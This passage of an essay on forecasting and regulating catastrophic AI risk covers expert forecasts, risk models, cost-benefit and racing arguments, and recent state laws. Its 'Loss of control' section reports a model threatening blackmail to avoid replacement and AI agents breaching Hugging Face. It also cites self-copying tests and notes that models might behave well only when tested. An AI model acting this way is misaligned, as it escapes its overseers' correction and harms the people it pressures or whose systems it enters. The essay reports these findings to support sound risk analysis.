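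In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Models reached that standard in 2025. But the trial suggests that a model's ability to answer test questions may do little to help a beginner with laboratory work, so the experts may have given the test too much weight. A global catastrophe would also have to kill a hundred times as many people. Somebody would have to obtain or design a pathogen that spreads well, produce it and release it, and it would have to spread widely before health authorities could contain it.

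**Loss of control.** Experiments show that models sometimes act against their operators' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did in the breach of Hugging Face. In a test that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened in 96% of runs to expose an executive's affair after learning that he planned to replace it. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models' success rate in its simplified tests of self-copying rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

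A model that can copy itself in a test might still have no lasting goal of doing so. To cause a global catastrophe on its own initiative, an AI system would need persistent aims that conflict with people's, computers that nobody could switch off, and enough power to overcome governments and the AI systems working for them. Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the last requirement. Sceptics thought that it would be difficult to kill the millions of people who live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that AI has many possible methods and might need to succeed only once. Measurements cover less of the path to this catastrophe than to the others, and it accounts for most of the concern about extinction.

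**Autonomous weapons.** Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that drones caused most casualties at the front, perhaps 70–80%. People still steer nearly all of these drones, although software increasingly guides the final approach when the enemy jams the radio link. We can learn from the casualty figures how deadly cheap drones are, but little about a war between fully autonomous forces.

Escalation is the more likely way for a catastrophe to reach global scale. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of them. But no government has given such a model authority to launch, and a model may take more risks when it can detect that a crisis is simulated. The danger depends on how much AI adds to the existing risk of nuclear war. The tournament's superforecasters put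 the chance of nuclear weapons killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%. If AI raised that chance by a tenth, to 4.4%, the added 0.4 percentage points would equal a fifth of their total estimate for AI.

**Sudden unemployment.** Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Two months later, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both results can be true, because young people in exposed jobs are a small share of workers.

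AI would cause mass unemployment only if it replaced people of all ages in many occupations faster than employers created other work. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. These are nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled idea of how fast jobs could disappear.

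### Breaking a scenario into numbers

To estimate the chance of a nuclear accident, engineers would normally trace the ways it could happen and estimate how likely each step is, rather than ask an expert for a single guess. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should do the same. They complain that published estimates mostly measure what a model can do. A capability score leaves out who would misuse the system, against whom, and how much harm would follow, so they think it should be only one input to a risk model.

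SaferAI, the organisation where most of them work, has published models of this kind for cyber-attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, presents nine. Each model splits an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of getting through each stage, and the harm a successful attack causes. The table uses invented numbers to show that structure for attacks by ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment.

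| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 75 |
| Attacks per gang each year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of spreading once inside | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of locking the important files | 60% | 60% |
| Harm from a successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm each year | $180 million | $864 million |

Expected harm is the product of the other rows, and here it rises by a factor of 4.8. The number of gangs rises by a factor of 1.5, the frequency of attacks by 2, and the chance of success by 1.6. This breakdown shows where a precaution could help. An AI developer that stopped its model from automating attacks might prevent the doubling in attack frequency, even if the model still gave good advice about breaking into networks.

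It also shows how errors build up. Suppose the estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the overall chance of success are each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three err in the same direction, for instance because one optimistic expert supplied them, the result is wrong by a factor of eight. The expected harm with AI could then be as low as $108 million, which is less than without AI, or as high as $6.9 billion. Barrett and colleagues handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its plausible range and calculates the harm, giving a spread of results.

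Steps in an attack can also depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues recommend modeling this with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that lead into it. In phishing, for example, an attacker sends messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords. Suppose that half of the messages are convincing. A convincing message has a 50% chance of passing the spam filter and, if it passes, a 20% chance of being clicked. For a clumsy message, the chances are 20% and 5%. Multiplying the average chances, 35% and 12.5%, gives a success rate of 4.4%, but the true rate is 5.5% because convincing messages are more likely both to pass the filter and to be clicked.

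Both methods still rely on guesswork. Barrett and colleagues took their estimates from a panel of experts and from language models instructed to answer as experts would. They used benchmark scores to estimate how much an AI system would help attackers, but nobody has yet checked the link between scores and real attacks. Touzet and colleagues list that check as future work. Investigators could eventually count the gangs and attacks in ordinary cybercrime and correct the model. A model of a global catastrophe couldn't be corrected this way, so its numbers would stay close to the experts' first guesses.

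In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates presents a multi-step model that gives about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that averages mislead when each step is very uncertain. Suppose that a catastrophe needs three independent steps, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk is 12.5%, but there is a 50% chance that at least two steps have the low probability, which puts the risk below 1%. Someone who must decide before learning which case is true should still use 12.5% to calculate the expected loss. The wide spread is a reason to pay for research that would narrow it.

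### Whether governments should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should ignore these probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

An insurer can estimate risk from past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers, but nothing like human extinction by AI has happened before. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help, titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, because the worry is about future systems. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to make an estimate for large ones that nobody has seen, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments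 will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which titotal calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while three-quarters of its superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does little to show that a forecaster isn't exaggerating small risks, because such exaggeration hardly affects ordinary scores. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that the accurate one would score better.

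This calculation makes the bias seem harder to detect than it is, because it mixes the rare events with ordinary ones, which hide the difference. An examiner who looked only at the second forecaster's 1% predictions would notice the bias much sooner. By the rule of three, if none of 300 independent events that she called 1% likely happened, her figure would already look too high. For AI, it is difficult to find 300 events similar enough to a global catastrophe for the results to apply.

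Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention that forecasters may also err in the other direction, but set this aside because advocates of restrictive policies rely on high estimates and so must defend them. Their main concern is legitimacy. They think a government that limits what people may do should be able to explain why, and that citing some experts' feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor explanation.

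A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities that nobody can check. More generally, a government that declines to estimate the risk and restricts nothing still acts as though the risk were too small to justify a restriction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating a probability makes people accountable, because others can later see who was right about the progress of AI.

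Another reply is that the wide variation in the estimates doesn't matter, because nearly all of them are above any limit that society would tolerate. The British nuclear bands can be used to test this. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.13% is about 1 in 3,600 a year and the experts' 12% is about 1 in 610. An event that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person a one-in-ten chance of dying, so an individual's yearly risk would be 1 in 36,000 on the first estimate and 1 in 6,100 on the second. A nuclear site that posed the first risk would have to make every reasonably practicable improvement, and one that posed the second would be in the unacceptable band. The nuclear regulator also has an upper figure of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The superforecasters' yearly estimate is about 28 times that figure, and the experts'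 is about 164 times.

So a regulator who applied nuclear standards would have to act whichever group was right, and the sixfold disagreement would affect only how much the regulator should do. The tournament's participants seem to have reached a similar view. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

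The reply fails if both groups' estimates are far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. If the true chance of such an event by 2100 were 1 in a million, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 780 million, too low to concern a nuclear regulator. The survey answers can't rule this out, because agreement among forecasters with similar biases isn't independent evidence. But a sceptic who relies on a figure that low also has to justify it, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, neither past cases nor theory can do that.

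It is also unclear which precautions the forecasts assume. An estimate of the danger from asteroids can leave out any attempt to deflect them, so a government can use it to decide whether to try. AI forecasters, however, usually include the precautions they expect people to take. Some respondents to the 2026 survey gave low figures because they thought smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. Those low figures are not a reason to forgo such rules, because they depend on governments imposing them.

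### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a further weakness, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose that scientists argue that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. That is the probability if their argument is sound. They may have used the wrong theory, left something out of their model or made a mistake in arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

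*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the second term is 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the scientists' figure of one in a billion. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong, so reducing their figure to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

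Serious scientific errors are common enough to matter when estimating risks. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because one form of lithium in the bomb took part in the reaction, which they had assumed it would not do. Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to argue that the chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is far higher than one in a billion, even when good scientists have reviewed it.

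*P*(*X* | not *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest term to estimate. A flaw in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. A new breakfast cereal would almost certainly be harmless even if a mathematician made a mistake while proving that it can't end the world. For a particle collider, the probability after discovering a flaw would depend on what else physicists knew, such as the evidence from cosmic rays. A second argument that relies on different assumptions therefore helps much more than a refinement of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

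The formula applies to the lowest AI forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is badly mistaken, and the experts' figure of 1 in 5,000 is right in that case, the combined estimate is about 3 in a million. That is three times as high as the superforecasters' estimate but still very low. Over longer periods, the adjustment grows in absolute terms but can be small relative to the original estimate. For extinction by 2100, the two groups' figures are within a factor of eight, so a 1% chance of error hardly changes the superforecasters' answer.

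Ord and colleagues' point matters more when a developer claims to have proved its system safe. Suppose the developer multiplies the failure rates of three safeguards and reports a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. A regulator should first ask how likely it is that the safeguards don't fail independently. If that probability is 1 in 100, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 10,000, the risk is at least 1 in a million.

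## When extra precaution is worth its cost

A regulator who has an estimate of the risk and a tolerable probability must still decide how much to spend on reducing the risk and which benefits to give up. Economists would apply Learned Hand's test to everyone's losses, not just those a firm might have to pay for, and stop spending when the next dollar would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar.

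Suppose a country of 100 million people faces a 1 in 1,000 chance over the next ten years of an AI disaster that would kill a tenth of them. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths, or $100 billion at $10 million a life. Independent testing of new models would cost $2 billion and cut the risk to 8 in 10,000, preventing 2,000 deaths on average, a benefit of $20 billion. Better security at data centres would then cost another $5 billion and cut the risk further to 7 in 10,000, a benefit of $10 billion. Holding back every new model for a year would cost another $30 billion in lost benefits and cut the risk to 5 in 10,000, a benefit of $20 billion.

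The country does better without the delay, which loses $10 billion, even though the three precautions together cost $37 billion and gain $50 billion. If the delay cut the risk to 3 in 10,000 instead, it would gain $40 billion and be worth having, even though the disaster would be the same size. ALARP is stricter than this test, and if it limited costs to three times the gain, it would require even the less effective delay.

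### What governments should pay

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied this reasoning to human extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004). He deliberately set the value of the loss low, at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each person then alive. At that value, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which was enough to make him doubt that the Brookhaven collider was worth running.

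When nobody knew how likely a disaster was, Posner calculated the probability implied by a government's spending on prevention, dividing that spending by the size of the loss. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. Dividing that by a loss of $600 trillion implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 150 million. If astronomers think the risk is higher, the budget looks too small. But this holds only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth, the implied risk is ten times as high, and the same budget may be about right.

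Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the American government's usual method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates gives them a 17% chance of such an event in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. They propose a set of programmes, from prototype vaccines to research on AI safety, that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

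1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the programmes lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

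About 80% of this benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The programmes therefore pass the test even if we ignore the benefits to foreigners and future generations. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The least certain figure is the cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a great many possible worlds that fit our present evidence, the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. They call this a low bar, but on their cautious assumptions the programmes break even at 0.062 percentage points, so they would not be worth their cost if the true cut were half as large as claimed.

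Their result also shows little about AI by itself. They list about $320 billion of spending, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance and nearly all the rest for pandemics. To pay for itself, the AI spending would have to cut the ten-year risk by about 1 in 65,000. That looks easy if the risk from AI is anywhere near Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, but it is impossible if the whole risk is 1 in a million.

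Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their argument because counting them would justify extreme sacrifices today, which voters would reject. They think this omission matters little, because the first precautions bring most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever precaution comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

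### How much risk a dollar removes

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

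In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for some years, after which the disaster either happens or doesn't. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He counts only people alive now. Under these assumptions, Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP, or over $4 trillion, on reducing the risk every year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption affects that share.

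| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
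| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Spending should be lower than the baseline when it does little to reduce the risk, and also when it reduces the risk very effectively, because then a smaller sum is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

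The zeros come from runs in which the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Let *e* be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* the number of years available, and *W* the most that a person would pay to escape the removable risk, measured in years of income. Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

*e* × *T* × *W* < 1.

At baseline, *e* is 0.5, *T* is 10 and *W* is 0.6, so the product is 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

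In Jones's model, with the other baseline values unchanged, the break-even risk, above which some spending is justified, is about 0.33% a decade. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction by AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.38% a decade for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Only the experts' figure is high enough to justify any spending.

That zero depends on the curve Jones uses to link spending to risk. On his baseline curve, the first $1 billion removes about 1 part in 80,000 of the risk. At the superforecasters' figure, Americans still face about 165,000 expected deaths over the decade, worth $1.65 trillion, so $1 billion pays for itself if it removes 1 part in 1,650 of the risk. The first projects could easily do better than Jones's curve, because Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year,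 and some of the best ideas may still lack money. Nobody has measured how much risk those projects would remove. This is the weakest point in every such calculation, because researchers can't count the catastrophes that their papers and tests prevented.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that even at a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But the paper assumes that this spending always prevents the catastrophe, because it compares a risky AI with one that is certain to turn out well once people have paid.

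### The cost of waiting

Besides costing money, delaying AI leads to more deaths if AI would have saved people who die in the meantime. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) asked what one-off chance of killing everyone people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. If each doubling of income is worth the same to them, they should accept 33%. If extra income loses its value faster than that, as most economists assume, they should accept 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more goods and lose everything if they die. But if AI would also halve death rates, even very cautious people should accept 25%. The calculation counts only people's total chance of dying, whatever the cause.

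Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. He compares advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

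(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m* be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 in 40), *n* the yearly chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Each year of waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone but lets more people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance, and waiting should stop, when the risk has fallen to

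(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*).

The table gives this stopping point and Bostrom's best waiting times.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

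A long delay is worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These times depend heavily on the assumption that 1 in 40 people die each year. Bostrom chose that rate so that people would live 40 more years on average, but 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than he assumes. With a death rate of 0.8%, the 8-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. If his other assumptions are right, the best wait is between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

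Counting future people makes a larger difference. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper, but in 2003 he showed that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk. In the same case, where a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 7 years if a successful launch would be followed by one more population the size of today's, with equally long lives. With a hundred such populations, it rises to about 56 years, by which time, on Bostrom's assumptions, three-quarters of the people now alive would have died. The calculation assumes that safety work never slows down and that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait, and both assumptions favour delay.

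Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow after a year or so, when they have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice would be misleading if a system became dangerous before deployment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

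Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong criticism. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion, readers objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, because they also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that they do. He said he doesn't endorse the paper's stance as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out as one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. That spending doesn't show that voters would accept a large chance of extinction in return for longer lives.

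Other readers pointed out that AI could lead to something worse than everyone dying, such as a few people ruling the rest forever, and that ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests the second possibility. In one of his scenarios, where AI is ready now with a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medicine had already cut death rates as far as AI would, the best pause would be 6.3 years. Funding research on ageing is therefore partly a substitute for rushing AI.

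### Precaution on both sides

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle can't tell regulators what to do. The principle requires them to act against any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and action is expensive. Sunstein objected that regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids acting, not acting and everything in between. For example, a regulator who holds back a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

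The dispute over AI illustrates his point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only more slowly. The strong principle would therefore forbid both building advanced AI and choosing not to build it.

Sunstein later defended a narrower principle, under which regulators may take special measures when the worst outcome is catastrophic and they can't reliably estimate its probability, provided they consider what the measures cost and what new risks they create. For irreversible harm, he argued that society should be willing to pay to keep its options open until it knows more, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares later.

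The value of waiting depends on how much people would learn in the meantime. Suppose that an AI system has a 95% chance of being safe and worth 100 to society, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000. Launching now is worth 45 on average. Waiting a year to run tests reduces the average by 10. If the tests were certain to detect a dangerous system, society could cancel the launch, and waiting would be worth 85. If the tests could not detect one, waiting would be worth only 35. Waiting is the better choice if the tests have more than a 20% chance of detecting a dangerous system. That chance would be lower if a dangerous system could recognise tests and behave well in them.

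The narrower principle favours delay because a society that waits too long can still build AI later, though too late for the people who died in the meantime, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. This argument is weaker if a pause could itself lead to catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that countries might go to war over suspected cheating, or that the body enforcing a worldwide ban might turn into a global tyranny. If those dangers are serious, a regulator has to go back to estimating how likely catastrophe is with and without a pause.

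### When one developer holds back

So far we have assumed that a single decision-maker chooses the level of care for everyone. In practice several developers compete, and one that slows down may just give another the lead. A game with two developers, A and B, shows when this is a good reason not to slow down.

Developers A and B can each be careful or fast, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. The winner's system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if the winner was careful and a 10% chance if the winner was fast. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 200. When both are careful, each expects to gain 50 from the prize and lose 2 from a possible disaster, for a net of 48. The table gives A's result first and B's second, rounded.

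| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 48, 48 | −8, 72 |
| **A is fast** | 72, −8 | 30, 30 |

Developers A and B each gain by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and end up with 30, although both would prefer the 48 they could have had by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise. A penalty of 40 for going fast would solve it, because each developer would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did.

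Now suppose each developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead of 200. If both are careful, each gets 40, and one that switched to fast would get −1. If both are fast, each gets −50, and one that switched to careful would get −81. Each developer now wants to be careful if it expects the other to be, and fast if it doesn't. They need no penalty, but each must be able to check what the other is doing. Evidence of danger that convinces both developers can therefore make an agreement much easier to keep. Under either set of numbers, people with no share in the prize are safer if both developers are careful.

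The objection to unilateral restraint is most persuasive when the developer considering slowing down is already the safer one. Suppose A's system carries a 5% risk even when A hurries, while B's carries 10%. If they race with equal chances of winning, the overall risk is 7.5%. Suppose care would cut the risk from A's system to 1%. If being careful lowers A's chance of winning to 10%, the overall risk rises to 9.1%, but if A keeps a 40% chance, it falls to 6.4%. The break-even point is a 28% chance. A developer that says it can't slow down is therefore claiming that a precaution would use up too much of its lead, and outsiders should ask for evidence of this. Many precautions, such as isolating test computers properly, take only days or weeks.

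Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leader uses its lead for extra safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He judged in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. If two countries are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. He also warns that a pause could drive work into secret or military programmes, or let faster chips accumulate so that progress jumps dangerously when work resumes.

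*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish developers who value their own survival should still accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. If new safety methods make a system safe enough to satisfy its developer but not everyone else, the developer may launch it sooner than fear would otherwise have allowed.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

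Precaution against future risks may also draw attention away from the harms that AI already does. The *Nature* editors whom Huw Price criticised feared that talk of doomsday would do this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this effect among the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

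People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe both before and after reading those headlines. Because the headlines were randomly assigned, they explain the difference between the groups, rather than the readers' earlier opinions.

The experiments can't show that the same is true of governments. A survey participant can give the highest rating to every risk on the list, but a parliamentary committee that spends its one free afternoon on rogue AI can't also spend it on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions soon after people read a few headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. The participants were not the officials, editors and research funders who decide what gets attention. Finding out whether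 crowding out happens among those decision-makers would require tracking committee hearings, grants and regulators' staff time over several years.

Hoes drew a modest conclusion in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the result, goes further and advises readers to assume in general that such claims of distraction are false. Three experiments on public opinion don't support so broad a rule.

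Competition for money is probably a smaller problem than competition for people. Shulman and Thornley's AI programme would cost at most $1 billion a year, a tiny part of the American federal budget. But few people can both test a frontier model and explain the results to a court or a minister. If a regulator has only three such experts and assigns them all to engineered pandemics, nobody is left to examine a welfare agency's faulty software. The conflict is least serious for precautions that serve both purposes, such as compulsory accident reporting, and most serious for work like testing a model's knowledge of virology, which doesn't help people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused loans.

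## What laws and AI developers require today

Legislators and AI developers have already adopted some precautions, though economists have not settled how much precaution is justified. Three American states now have laws on the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

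The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models through its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

### How large a harm counts

The table lists the size of harm that each law or company policy addresses. Anthropic's figures come from the first version of its policy, which it rewrote in 2026.

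| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion of property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | The same | The same |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
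| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Severe harm | No figure | No figure |

The Californian text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts only harm from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
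- it carries out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate (2026) used the same wording in its amendment, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California and New York both started with a higher figure, 100 people. It appeared in an earlier draft of California's bill, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, and in the bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025, according to the Kiowa County Press.

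A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, which is 16 million times 50 and 8 million times 100. Ten million deaths, Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker, is 200,000 times the state figure of 50 and at least a thousand times the companies' "thousands". HSE's limit for British chemical sites also applies to accidents that kill 50 people, so the states use "catastrophic" for events that ordinary safety regulation already covers.

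A low threshold has practical advantages. Someone who makes a virus with an AI model's help can't know whether it will kill 60 people or 60 million, and the AI developer's precautions would be much the same for both. If a law applied only above ten million deaths, a developer could argue that no particular virus was likely to kill that many people. Smaller disasters also happen often enough for people to learn from them. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought AI was more likely than not to cause one by 2050.

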